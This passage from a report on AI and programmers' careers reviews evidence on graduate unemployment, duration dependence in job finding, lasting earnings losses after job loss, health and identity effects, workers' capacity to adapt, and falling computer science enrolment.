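| Computer engineering | $90,000 | 7.8% | 15.8% |

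*US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026) reports that computer science had the fifth-highest unemployment rate of 73 subjects. Yet roughly three quarters of computer science graduates in the labour force had a job that normally requires a degree, compared with fewer than 60 percent of graduates overall. This may be partly because computer science graduates wait longer for a suitable job. A philosophy graduate who becomes a waiter after a month counts as underemployed, while a computer science graduate who keeps applying for programming jobs counts as unemployed. Philosophy graduates also often continue their studies, and the figures exclude students.

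The ranking is also imprecise because the survey reaches few young graduates in any one subject. In *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*, the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, calculated that the previous year's published unemployment rate of 7.5 percent for computer engineering had a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 11 percent. The increase in the computer science rate from 6.1 percent in 2023 to 7.0 percent in 2024 could therefore be due to chance. In the same analysis, unemployment across a broader group of six computing subjects rose from just under 4 percent in 2022 to just under 6 percent in 2023, and 90 percent of these young graduates had a job in 2023.

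AI is only one possible cause of graduate unemployment. According to The Daily Upside, New York Fed researchers attribute 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, blames a low hiring rate across the economy and notes that the information industry employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. Software jobs are unusually easy to do remotely, so the remote-work explanation could apply especially to them.

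### Why job finding slows down

The long-term unemployed find jobs at a lower rate than people who have just lost one. Between 2008 and 2014, unemployed Americans had about a 25 percent chance of finding work in a given month early in their search, but only about 10 percent after a year (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, 2015, *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed*).

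One explanation is duration dependence, in which the time out of work itself lowers a person's chances of being hired. Their skills may fade, they may lose professional contacts, and they may become discouraged and apply for fewer jobs. Employers may also assume that an applicant who has been searching for ten months has already failed several interviews.

The rival explanation is that the most employable people find jobs first. Suppose 100 programmers lose their jobs on the same day. Fifty of them have a 30 percent chance of finding work each month, the other fifty have a 6 percent chance, and these chances never change. In the first month the average chance is 18 percent. After six months, about six people in the first group and 34 or 35 in the second are still looking, so the average chance has fallen to 9.5 percent. A researcher who could not tell the two groups apart might conclude that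 six months of unemployment had nearly halved each person's chance of finding work.

The effect of waiting on employers' responses matters to someone deciding how long to hold out for a programming job. If waiting doesn't harm her chances, she loses income each extra month, but employers remain as likely to respond. If it does, a few months of bad luck early in her search can lead to much longer unemployment.

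### Experiments with fictitious résumés

In *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) tested how employers react to unemployment by sending invented résumés to 3,040 job openings in sales, customer service and office administration. They sent 12,054 résumés in 2011 and 2012, across the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. About a quarter of the applicants appeared to have a job. For the rest, the researchers randomly chose a length of unemployment between 1 and 36 months.

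About 7 percent of applications led to an interview invitation after one month of unemployment, compared with about 4 percent after eight months. Beyond eight months, more time out of work made almost no further difference. The lengths of unemployment were assigned at random, so differences in ability between applicants cannot explain the decline.

The effect was stronger in cities with low unemployment. When jobs are plentiful, an employer may wonder why nobody else has hired the applicant. A long gap is weaker evidence against an applicant when jobs are so scarce that even good candidates search for months. If employers reason this way about programmers, a slump in software hiring should make a gap on a programmer's résumé less damaging.

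In a similar experiment, Farber and colleagues (2015) sent applications for office jobs from invented women with degrees and long work histories, and reported no link between time out of work and callbacks. They suspected that their result differed from the earlier one because of age, since the applicants in the earlier experiment were 27 on average. *Whom Do Employers Want?* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2018) therefore repeated the test with applicants from their early twenties to their early sixties. Gaps of up to 24 weeks made no difference at any age, but the callback rate was 11.6 percent after 24 weeks and 9.1 percent after 52.

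Age therefore does not seem to explain the disagreement, and neither does the state of the economy. The later experiment took place in 2017, when unemployment was much lower, so by Kroft and colleagues' reasoning an employment gap should have mattered more.

None of these experiments covered software jobs. The closest evidence comes from studies of graduates that Farber and colleagues review. A Swedish experiment found that more than six months of unemployment hurt less educated workers but had no effect on highly educated ones, and an American experiment found no effect for recent graduates. Employers may care less about a gap when they can judge an applicant by a degree and a detailed work history, though this evidence comes from occupations where skills probably go out of date more slowly than in programming.

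In the 2018 experiment, applicants for the more skilled office jobs received fewer callbacks if they already had a job than if they were unemployed. Across the whole experiment, 12.6 percent of unemployed applicants received a callback, compared with 10.2 percent of those in a lower-level job. Employers may have assumed that people with jobs would be harder to recruit, or that someone working in a shop was unsuited to an office. If software employers react the same way, Hannah's job in the clothes shop could hurt her applications more than a few months of unemployment would.

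### Following real job seekers

Résumé experiments measure how often employers invite applicants to interview, not how often they hire them. *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, by Jarosch and Pilossoph, estimates that even a steep fall in callbacks has only a modest effect on how quickly people find work, because the employer would often have chosen someone else after the interview anyway.

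*Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell* (Cederlöf and Roman, 2025) uses 2.4 million monthly reports in which unemployed Swedes listed their applications and interviews. The chance of an interview fell by about 6 percent a month when averaged over everyone still unemployed, but by only about 0.8 percent a month when each person was compared with themselves earlier in the search. Over a year, the first rate would cut the chance of an interview by about half and the second by 9 percent. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from changes in who was still looking.

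The Swedish job seekers also generally kept looking for work. Each person applied for jobs at about the same rate until shortly before starting a new one, although the rate fell by around 10 percent when their unemployment benefits ran out and many entered training or work programmes.

Comparing each person's results at different points in their search can also mislead. A search usually ends soon after a successful interview, so interviews may cluster at the end of each person's record and hide an earlier decline. In simulations, *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (2025) found that this method gave largely inaccurate results for callbacks. But *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment* (Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2025) used different Swedish records and also concluded that changes in who remains unemployed explain most of the fall in job finding.

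Bhagia found a larger effect of unemployment itself in the United States, at least in the first months. The study compared workers who had more than two months' notice of a layoff with similar workers who had one to two months' notice. More of the long-notice group found jobs early. After 12 weeks, those who remained found work more slowly than the remaining short-notice workers, as expected if the most employable people had already left the long-notice group. The size of the difference shows how much people's prospects varied from the start.

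The rate at which people left unemployment fell by 43.6 percent over the first five months. The changing mix of job seekers explained only a quarter of this fall, so individuals' own chances of leaving unemployment fell by roughly a third. Their chances then improved until benefits ran out and held steady after that, so the changing mix explains most of the decline over 48 weeks. The estimate depends on the two groups being alike in ways the survey did not record.

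Delay in finding work may therefore harm an unemployed programmer most in the first few months, and less in each month after that. The two explanations can also reinforce each other. If employers know that strong candidates usually find work quickly, they may reject a strong candidate who has simply been unlucky.

### Searching for software work

A year out of work may hurt a programmer more than an office administrator because programming tools change so quickly. A programmer laid off in August 2025 and still searching a year later would have missed much of the shift from asking an AI assistant for individual functions to supervising agents. She could practise at home with tools she paid for herself, but she would find it harder to get experience using them on a large company's old code, with colleagues reviewing the results.

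Employers increasingly ask for that experience. Andrew Lai runs an Australian centre that helps small businesses adopt AI. In Information Age's *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026), he says that when he recruited junior developers, nearly every applicant claimed to use AI daily, but very few could show anything they had built with it. Lai now asks to see a working product and gives little weight to certificates. This could help unemployed programmers, who can build a small product without an employer, but it favours those who can afford to spend weeks on unpaid work.

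Kye Mitchell of the recruitment firm Experis told CIO Dive that slower hiring had made experienced technology staff easier to recruit, and advised companies to choose adaptable people over those with narrow skills. Kevin Thompson, who runs a financial firm, told Blake that anyone who loses a job should prepare for three to six months without work, possibly longer, or a significant pay cut. These accounts illustrate what job seekers may face, but they do not show how common it is. Lai's article also reports that employment in software development in Australia has grown by 25 percent since November 2022, while online forums are full of people who have sent hundreds of applications and heard almost nothing. Both can be true because employment figures do not include people looking for work.

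AI also makes it easier to apply, and many of the cover letters Lai received had clearly come from an AI tool. Suppose 200 programmers compete for 20 jobs and each sends ten applications, so every employer receives 100. If AI lets each programmer send 50, every employer receives 500, but there are still only 20 jobs. Cederlöf and Roman estimate that in Sweden, doubling the number of applications over three months raised the chance of an interview by about 30 percent, but an individual loses that advantage if everyone else applies more too.

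An employer with 500 applications needs a quick way to reject most of them. Farber and colleagues suggested in 2015 that personnel departments might mechanically reject applicants whose latest job did not match the vacancy. Software that applied this rule would reject a developer who had spent the past year driving a delivery van, however good her earlier work was.

Some economists expect long employment gaps to matter more when many people apply, because an employer with several suitable candidates may pick the one most recently employed. Kroft and colleagues found the opposite across US cities, but they ran their experiment a decade before applicants could use AI to write hundreds of application letters.

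## Lasting effects of job loss on earnings, health and identity

A programmer who finds work after a long search may still earn less for years than if she had kept her old job. Economists call this lasting loss an earnings scar. Most of the evidence comes from displaced workers, people who lost a job because their employer closed, shrank or abolished the position, and few of them were programmers. Displaced workers' losses often lasted ten or twenty years, and were larger when technology had changed their old occupation.

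### How economists measure an earnings scar

A displaced worker's old salary is a poor yardstick, because she would probably have received raises if she had stayed. Suppose a developer earned $100,000 before a layoff and earns $95,000 five years later, while similar developers who kept their jobs went from $100,000 to $115,000. Her pay has fallen by only 5 percent, but the layoff has cost her 20 percent of her old salary. Economists find the loss by comparing the two changes:

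earnings loss = (change for workers who stayed − change for displaced workers) / displaced workers' earlier earnings

In the example, this is (15,000 + 5,000) / 100,000.

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) is the best-known use of this method. It uses quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 for one in twenty employees in Pennsylvania to compare 9,568 people who left their employer after 1979 with 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in the sample had worked for their employer since at least 1974.

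Employers may lay off their weakest staff first, and those workers' earnings might have fallen behind anyway. Jacobson and colleagues therefore focused on firms that had shrunk by more than 30 percent, where a departure is weak evidence of the worker's ability. Six years after leaving such a firm, workers still earned 25 percent less than expected, with little sign of further recovery after the third year.

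The losses began about three years before people left. By their last quarter at the firm, they were earning about $1,000 less than expected, partly because of temporary layoffs. Comparing later earnings only with those of the final year would have understated the loss by nearly 50 percent.

Manufacturing workers who lost their jobs and found new ones in the same narrow industry still earned 20 percent less than expected, and those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from something tied to the old employer, though they could not identify it. For a software engineer, it might be knowledge of a company's own programs, which is worth little to other employers.

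The study may exaggerate the loss because it compared displaced workers with people who had kept their jobs until the end of 1986 and were therefore unusually secure. But it also left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in Pennsylvania, and some of those people lost far more than 25 percent.

### Job loss in good and bad years

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They followed men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and lost their jobs in a mass layoff. The state of the economy at the time made a large difference:

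| Loss compared with similar men who stayed | Laid off in an expansion | Laid off in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 25% | 39% |
| 10 to 20 years later | about 10% | 15–20% |

Davis and von Wachter express these losses as one figure by adding up 20 years of them and discounting later years by 5 percent a year, so a dollar lost ten years from now counts as about 61 cents today. The total was 1.4 years of previous earnings for workers who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. For someone earning the average US developer's salary of $148,100, those totals would be about $207,000 and $415,000.

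National unemployment was only 4.0 percent in November 2026, which suggests that the lower figure is the better guide for programmers, but the national rate may not reflect a slump in one occupation or region. In Pennsylvania, workers laid off around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was much higher, lost about $700 more per quarter in the long run than those laid off around Philadelphia. Developers laid off when few companies are hiring developers may also face larger losses, even if the rest of the economy is doing well.

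These studies focus on the most damaging kind of job loss. Davis and von Wachter note that many layoffs, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship. A developer who loses a job after eight months and finds a similar one within six weeks is in a very different position from the men in their sample.

### What technology adds

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They measured technological change in each occupation by the increase in the share of job advertisements asking for computer or software skills between 2007 and 2017, which was largest for architects. Displaced workers from the occupations with the largest increases lost the most pay, and they found that workers who switched occupations accounted for these larger losses.

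Their explanation is that a worker can keep a job for years without a skill the employer would now require of a new hire. After a layoff, she must apply for jobs under the new requirements. If she cannot meet them, she moves to an occupation that still uses her skills but pays less.

A simple model in their online appendix shows when the average displaced worker loses. Let π be the share of displaced workers who lack the new skill, η the pay each of them loses by moving to the other occupation, and γ the raise the others get for working with the new technology. The average loss is

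πη − (1 − π)γ

which is positive if π is greater than γ / (η + γ). Suppose 40 percent of laid-off developers cannot supervise AI agents well enough to be hired and take jobs that pay $40,000 less, while the other 60 percent find development jobs that pay $10,000 more. The average loss is 0.4 × 40,000 − 0.6 × 10,000, or $10,000. The average hides the fact that most of the group gained.

A laid-off developer could suffer a lasting loss of earnings even while software development keeps growing. In the data, occupations with rapidly rising software requirements kept their share of employment on average. Average pay rose faster in these occupations than in others, and pay differences within them grew.

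*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at Goldman Sachs. They followed more than 20,000 Americans in long-running government surveys, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. They identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980, and compared people who lost jobs in them with other displaced workers and with people who were never displaced.

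Workers displaced from shrinking occupations took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their pay on returning to work fell by over 3 percent more. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

Mei and Rindels classified workers by occupation, so they also counted people laid off for reasons unrelated to technology. The occupations they studied are more like computer programming, an official job category that has long been shrinking, than software development.

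They attribute the losses mainly to occupational downgrading, a move to more routine work that requires less analysis and less contact with people. A developer who becomes a help-desk technician would be an example. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a study by Neffke and colleagues in which displaced workers who moved to occupations demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding occupations never did.

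The two American studies differ on how far an occupation has to decline before technology makes layoffs more costly, but both attribute the extra loss to workers having to leave their occupation, where their skills were worth more. Programmers who stay in software avoid much of that loss, as Flash developers generally did.

### People who were never hired

Hannah, the graduate in the clothes shop, cannot have an earnings scar in the sense used so far, because she never had a programming salary to lose. Researchers instead have to compare people like her with others who started work in a better year, a different occupation or a different city.

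The largest body of evidence concerns people who finish their education during a recession. Von Wachter (2020) reviews this research in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* and finds that they earn much less at first, but the gap tends to fade after ten to fifteen years. They also start in different occupations and at different kinds of employers, and change jobs to catch up.

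That recovery happens after the recession has ended and employers are hiring again. If AI coding tools permanently reduce the number of beginners' jobs, there may be no such recovery in programming. A graduate who starts 10 percent behind loses half a year's pay in total if she catches up steadily over ten years, but four years' pay if she stays 10 percent behind for forty years.

Telephone operators are a closer comparison because their jobs did not come back. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced dial service in more than half of its exchanges, so callers no longer needed an operator. *Automation and the Plight of Young Workers*, an early version of the research, reports that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched to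 dial service. These jobs had made up about 2 percent of young women's employment.

Cities switched to dial telephone service at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) could separate its effect from national trends in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as young women had been before it. Many became secretaries or did other office work, while others took lower-skilled service jobs. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

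This is encouraging for people young enough to choose another occupation before training for one, but less so for Hannah, who had paid for a computer science degree before starting her career. In this respect she is more like the operators who lost their jobs than the girls who later became secretaries. Office work was also expanding when dial service arrived, whereas AI tools can do parts of many office jobs in addition to programming.

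Beginners who are hired can also lose earnings in the long run. In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, Hombert and Matray (2019) studied skilled French workers who started their careers during the technology boom of the late 1990s. The share of these newcomers who went into information and communication technology rose from 17 to 31 percent during the boom, then fell back to 19 percent. Those who joined the sector between 1998 and 2001 started out earning 5 percent more than similar workers in other industries, but by 2015 they earned 6 percent less. Over fifteen years, their net loss was about 18,000 euros.

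People who joined the sector between 1994 and 1996, before the boom, had fallen just as far behind by 2015 as those who joined during it. This suggests that the gap did not arise because the boom attracted weaker candidates. Low pay at technology companies after the crash also seems an unlikely explanation, because people who joined between 2003 and 2005 soon caught up with their peers in other sectors.

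The workers who fell behind had all learned their trade on the technology of the 1990s and worked in scientific and technical jobs. Managers and business staff in the same sector did not fall behind. Job loss explained almost none of the earnings shortfall, most of which built up through smaller raises within jobs. Hombert and Matray conclude that the technical skills went out of date quickly, a conclusion they keep in the latest version of the paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026).

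This is some of the most relevant evidence for programmers because it concerns technical staff whose skills lost value while they were employed. Their closest counterparts today may be the junior engineers hired in large numbers in 2021, who spent their first years writing code by hand. However, a 6 percent loss is much smaller than the losses after mass layoffs, and French technology workers in the 1990s did not have to compete with software that could do their work.

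### Whether young programmers have less to lose

The Goldman Sachs study seems to contradict the evidence that AI hurts young workers most. Mei and Rindels found that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as others displaced from shrinking occupations. These workers changed occupation more easily and often moved up to more analytical work. Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* that workers who had spent less time with their employer also did better.

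The Stanford payroll study shows how many young people have jobs in occupations with high AI exposure, while Mei and Rindels estimate the cost of losing such a job. If 6 percent of young programmers lost their place in the occupation at a cost of $50,000 each, and 2 percent of older programmers lost theirs at a cost of $100,000 each, the average loss across all programmers in each group would still be higher for the young, at $3,000 compared with $2,000.

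In a study like Goldman's, Hannah might even belong to the comparison group of people who were never displaced. If technology keeps people like her out of good jobs and so lowers that group's earnings, displaced workers' losses look smaller than they are.

Davis and von Wachter report that displaced young workers earn less than others their age for 20 years. Researchers disagree about how much age affects the size of the loss. The published version of the Pennsylvania study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), found that losses depended only slightly on age, but a later Connecticut study cited by Manning and Aguirre found that older workers lost more than twice as much as younger ones.

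Differences in the kind of technology may explain part of the disagreement. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) compared the text of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, and linked the results to US earnings records from 1978 to 2016. They call a technology labour-saving if it relates to an occupation's routine tasks, and labour-augmenting if it relates to its non-routine tasks.

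Labour-saving technology reduced affected workers' earnings by similar amounts regardless of age or whether they had a degree. More than half of the average loss came from workers who changed employers and took large pay cuts. Labour-augmenting technology increased employment and raised newcomers' pay, but it reduced the earnings of experienced workers, particularly the older and better-paid ones. Kogan and colleagues suggest that these workers' skills suited an older generation of technology.

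AI coding tools could be labour-saving for juniors who write routine code and labour-augmenting for senior engineers who design systems. The fall in junior hiring after companies adopted GitHub Copilot is consistent with a labour-saving effect on juniors, since a technology that mainly augmented programmers should have helped newcomers. But senior engineers can't count on benefiting, because in past decades those who failed to adapt were often experienced staff.

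The young workers in the Goldman data escaped by moving into analytical jobs that computers could not yet do. AI tools can now do some of that work, so past mobility may poorly predict how easily young programmers will find an equally good occupation.

### Health, savings and family life

Job loss can shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania men from the 1970s and 1980s with death records from 1980 to 2006. Among men who had spent years with their employer, the death rate in the year after a mass layoff was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later the death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die one to one and a half years earlier.

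These percentages are increases in a low risk of death. If 2 in 1,000 men of a certain age would normally die in a year, a doubling adds 2 deaths per 1,000. The men were also very different from today's programmers. Many had worked in heavy industry, and they lost their jobs during one of the worst regional slumps in postwar America. Programmers usually have more savings and better job prospects, though Americans in all occupations often lose their employer's health insurance along with the job.

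The effect on mental health is better documented and probably more relevant to office workers. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined several hundred studies and found that 34 percent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of people with jobs. Some of the difference arises because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs. *Unemployment and Health* (Picchio and Ubaldi, 2024) reviewed 65 articles and found that the clearest effects were psychological, but that the average effect on health was small, and closer to zero in studies that accounted for poor health leading to job loss.

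Education seems to offer some protection against the distress of losing a job. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which highly educated people suffered less distress because they expected to find another job. That protection would weaken if programmers came to expect long searches. Programmers also tend to have both an education and a prestigious occupation, and in another study Manning and Aguirre cite, education reduced symptoms of depression after job loss but a prestigious occupation made people more vulnerable to them.

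Among older Americans who lost their jobs, those with below-median wealth had lasting symptoms of depression. After a job loss, Danish households cut their spending by an amount equal to about 30 percent of the income they lost. Half of the amount they covered themselves came from savings.

Losing a job early in a career can also delay home-buying and marriage. Mei and Rindels found that people displaced from shrinking occupations between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth than people who were never displaced, largely because they bought homes later. They were also less likely to be married at any given age. Marriage and home-buying depend on many things besides work, so some of these differences may have existed before the layoff.

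### Identity and self-blame

A programmer who loses her job may also lose a large part of her identity, especially if she spent years mastering a skill that few people had. For *A Company of One* (2011), the anthropologist Carrie Lane followed technology workers in Dallas who had lost their jobs after the dot-com boom ended. Many thought of themselves as independent businesses that had sold their services to one employer for a while. They saw layoffs as a normal part of a career and often did not blame the companies that had dismissed them.

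This attitude helped them keep their self-respect, since losing a job did not mean they had failed. But it also made each of them responsible for finding the next job, which became harder to bear as searches dragged on. Lane's interviewees had reason to expect demand for their skills to recover. A programmer who believes an AI agent has permanently taken over her work may find it harder to treat a layoff as a gap between clients.

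The sociologist Ofer Sharone interviewed unemployed white-collar workers in the San Francisco area and in Israel for *Flawed System/Flawed Self* (2013). The Americans tended to blame themselves when they failed to find work, while the Israelis tended to blame the hiring system.

Sharone attributes the difference in how American and Israeli job seekers experience rejection to how employers choose. American job seekers learned to present their personality and show that they would fit in, so a rejection felt like a judgment of who they were. In Israel, employers and agencies screened applicants by listed skills, experience and age, so rejected applicants felt that a crude filter had excluded them. Americans who blamed themselves became discouraged and gave up even when their skills were in demand.

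Software hiring has elements of both systems. A company may reject a developer because she lacks experience with a particular tool or because she did not get on with the team in an interview, and an applicant who never gets a reply cannot tell which reason applied. Sharone's comparison suggests that being rejected for not getting on with the team does more harm to a developer's self-image, although he did not study programmers separately.

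### How well protected programmers are

Programmers have several advantages over the Pennsylvania workers. Manning and Aguirre measured such advantages for 356 occupations that employ about 96 percent of US workers. Their index of "adaptive capacity" averages four components, each converted to a common scale: savings that people can spend quickly, skills that other occupations use, jobs in densely populated areas, and a low share of workers aged 55 or older. They then rank the occupations from 0 to 100 percent.

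*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scores occupations by how well their workers could adapt to losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. Web developers and software testers both score 97, so the average person in these jobs is better placed than 97 percent of US workers. The paper also lists software developers among the well-protected occupations. Computer programmers, in the narrow official sense, rank only in the middle of the highly exposed group, because they are older or their skills are more specialised. Clerical workers are in a much weaker position, with high AI exposure, small savings and fewer transferable skills.

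The index describes how well people could cope with losing a job, not how likely they are to lose it. It also gives its four components equal weight, though nobody has established that they matter equally. Manning and Aguirre chose them because each affected how displaced workers fared in earlier studies, but the evidence on education conflicts. In one study they cite, people with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages after displacement, while high-school dropouts lost 3 percent. A Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated.

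The weakest part of the index for programmers is the measure of transferable skills. For each occupation i, it averages the similarity between that occupation's skills and those of every other occupation j, giving more weight to large and growing ones:

transferability of i = Σ (jobs in j × similarity of i and j × (1 + growth of j)) / Σ (jobs in j × (1 + growth of j))

Suppose a programmer could move to only two occupations, each with a million jobs. The first has a similarity of 0.9, and official forecasters expect it to grow by 10 percent. The second has a similarity of 0.5, and they expect no growth. Her score is (1.1 × 0.9 + 0.5) / 2.1, or 0.71. If AI instead eliminated half of the jobs in the first occupation, her score would fall only to 0.63, although half of her best alternatives would be gone.

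The occupations most like programming, such as testing and data analysis, are also highly exposed to AI. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index works best when one worker loses a job while related occupations remain stable. The studies behind it mostly followed local layoffs, after which people could still find similar work elsewhere. If AI reduced hiring across all computing occupations at once, having many related occupations would help laid-off programmers much less.

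A worker's situation can also differ greatly from the average for their occupation. Manning and colleagues compare two computer network architects. One is 30, lives in San Francisco and has worked in several industries. The other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller city. Both get their occupation's score of 99, but the older one would probably find it much harder to get another job.

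A recent graduate with student loans and no experience may be just as far from the average, because she has been unable to get the kind of job that allows the typical developer to save. The index also leaves out the loss of meaning and identity, so a developer with a year's salary in the bank could score near the top and still take a layoff very hard.

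## How the prospect of AI changes career expectations

AI can change careers before anyone loses a job, because people choose what to study based on what they think it will be worth years later. Most young Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and computer science enrolment has fallen for two years in a row. These beliefs do not necessarily explain the decline, since people who expect AI to destroy jobs may not feel threatened themselves, and those who do may still keep their plans.

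### Beliefs about jobs in general

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults. It asked them to think about the United States over the next 20 years and choose whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who expected fewer jobs:

| Age | August 2024 | June 2026 |
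|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Young adults used to be less worried about jobs than middle-aged people, but that difference has disappeared. A European Commission survey found similar fears among younger workers, according to *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026).

Pew asked about jobs across the whole country over two decades, so a person can answer "fewer jobs" and still feel secure in their own. Many programmers do seem to feel secure. In 2025 the programming website Stack Overflow asked developers around the world whether AI was a threat to their current job, and 64 percent said no, down from 68 percent a year earlier. Most of these developers already had jobs, so their answers are weak evidence about people looking for their first. They also answered before AI agents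 could carry out day-long tasks.

### What students expect for themselves

The education company EAB surveyed more than 9,500 students for its 2026 study of first-year students, and 42 percent expected AI to influence their career path (WTOP, 2026). About 10 percent of those who entered college in 2025 had already changed their major because they worried about AI and job security.

A Gallup and Lumina Foundation poll of 3,801 students found that 47 percent had thought about switching majors because of AI, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*. Among bachelor's students, 16 percent said they had already changed their field. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *College students are changing course in search of 'AI-proof' majors* (2026) describes one student who switched, Josephine Timperman of Miami University in Ohio. She had chosen business analytics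 to learn specialised skills that would stand out to employers, but reconsidered because of AI.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, point out that the Gallup poll did not ask in which direction AI had pushed students. Some may have dropped computer science because AI can write code, while others may have taken it up to learn how AI works. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of attitudes to AI in computing education, surveyed 80 high school students. Eleven percent said generative AI had attracted them to studying computing, and 10 percent said it had put them off. The sample is small, but it shows how a poll could find that AI influenced a fifth of students even though it had little net effect on how many chose computing.

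### Computer science enrolment

Enrolment records show the direction. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which collects data from US colleges, compares autumn 2026 with a year earlier:

| Type of programme | Computing | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate | −10.4% | +2.0% |

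Computing enrolment at four-year colleges fell by 8.1 percent in autumn 2025, the steepest drop of any field, according to Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*. Preliminary figures show a further decline, which would leave it about a fifth below its autumn 2024 level, while undergraduate enrolment in all subjects grew by 0.6 percent. Palmer and Knott (2026) note in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that these figures could change in January, when the Clearinghouse publishes its final count, because only about 46 percent of institutions had sent data.

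Total enrolment includes students who chose their subject years ago, so the number of new students is a better measure of recent choices. The *Taulbee Survey 2025* by the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, found that the number of new computer science majors fell by 12.9 percent in 2025. In the 83 departments that the association has followed since 2020, there were still 19 percent more new majors than in that year. The same departments awarded a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2025, nearly 50 percent more than in 2020, because the large classes admitted earlier in the decade were graduating.

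Some students moved to fields close to computer science. The Computing Research Association found that the number of new bachelor's students rose by 1.2 percent in a different group of 95 departments, in a count that included computer engineering and information degrees. By autumn 2025, nearly 80,000 students were taking data science or data analytics, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. *Fewer US College Students Major in CS, More Choose Data Science, Engineering* reports from Clearinghouse data that engineering enrolment grew by 7.3 percent that year and electrical engineering by 14 percent. San Diego was the only University of California campus where the number of computer science majors did not decline, and the only one that had launched an AI major, according to Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*. Students of psychology, music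 and biology are adding AI as a secondary subject, according to Fortune's *The computer science major is dying* (2026).

Whether students appear to be avoiding AI-exposed degrees depends on how researchers classify engineering. Eckhardt and Goldschlag scored degrees by the AI exposure of the jobs graduates usually take, and counted engineering as highly exposed. On that measure, enrolment in the most exposed degrees was 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2017, and a degree's exposure did not significantly predict whether it gained or lost students between 2024 and 2025. Pierfrancesco Mei of Goldman Sachs scored more than 180 majors by the risk that AI would displace their graduates, and found that enrolment in low-risk fields grew by about 3 percent. Engineering and health care led that growth, according to BeInCrypto's *Students are Ditching Computer Science as AI Job Fears Grow*. Both analyses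 found that computer science was losing students, so students appear to be avoiding programming in particular rather than all AI-exposed subjects.

The decline may continue. The number of US high school students taking the main Advanced Placement programming exam, which covers college-level material, fell by about 17 percent between 2024 and 2026. Biology, chemistry and introductory physics each grew by more than 10 percent, according to the newsletter Tech Unpacked. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0 percent of computer science bachelor's students who started in autumn 2024 were still in college a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest fields, compared with 93.1 percent in engineering.

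Evidence about other ways into and out of programming is more limited. Coding bootcamps, short courses that promise to prepare adults for a software job in a few months, have declined. The education company 2U, which ran them for many universities, announced in late 2024 that it would stop offering them, which suggests that demand has weakened but not by how much. There are no official statistics on how many experienced developers leave because of AI. The payroll and GitHub Copilot studies show no sign of a mass departure, since employment of older developers grew and easier access to Copilot did not measurably increase separations.

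### Causes other than AI

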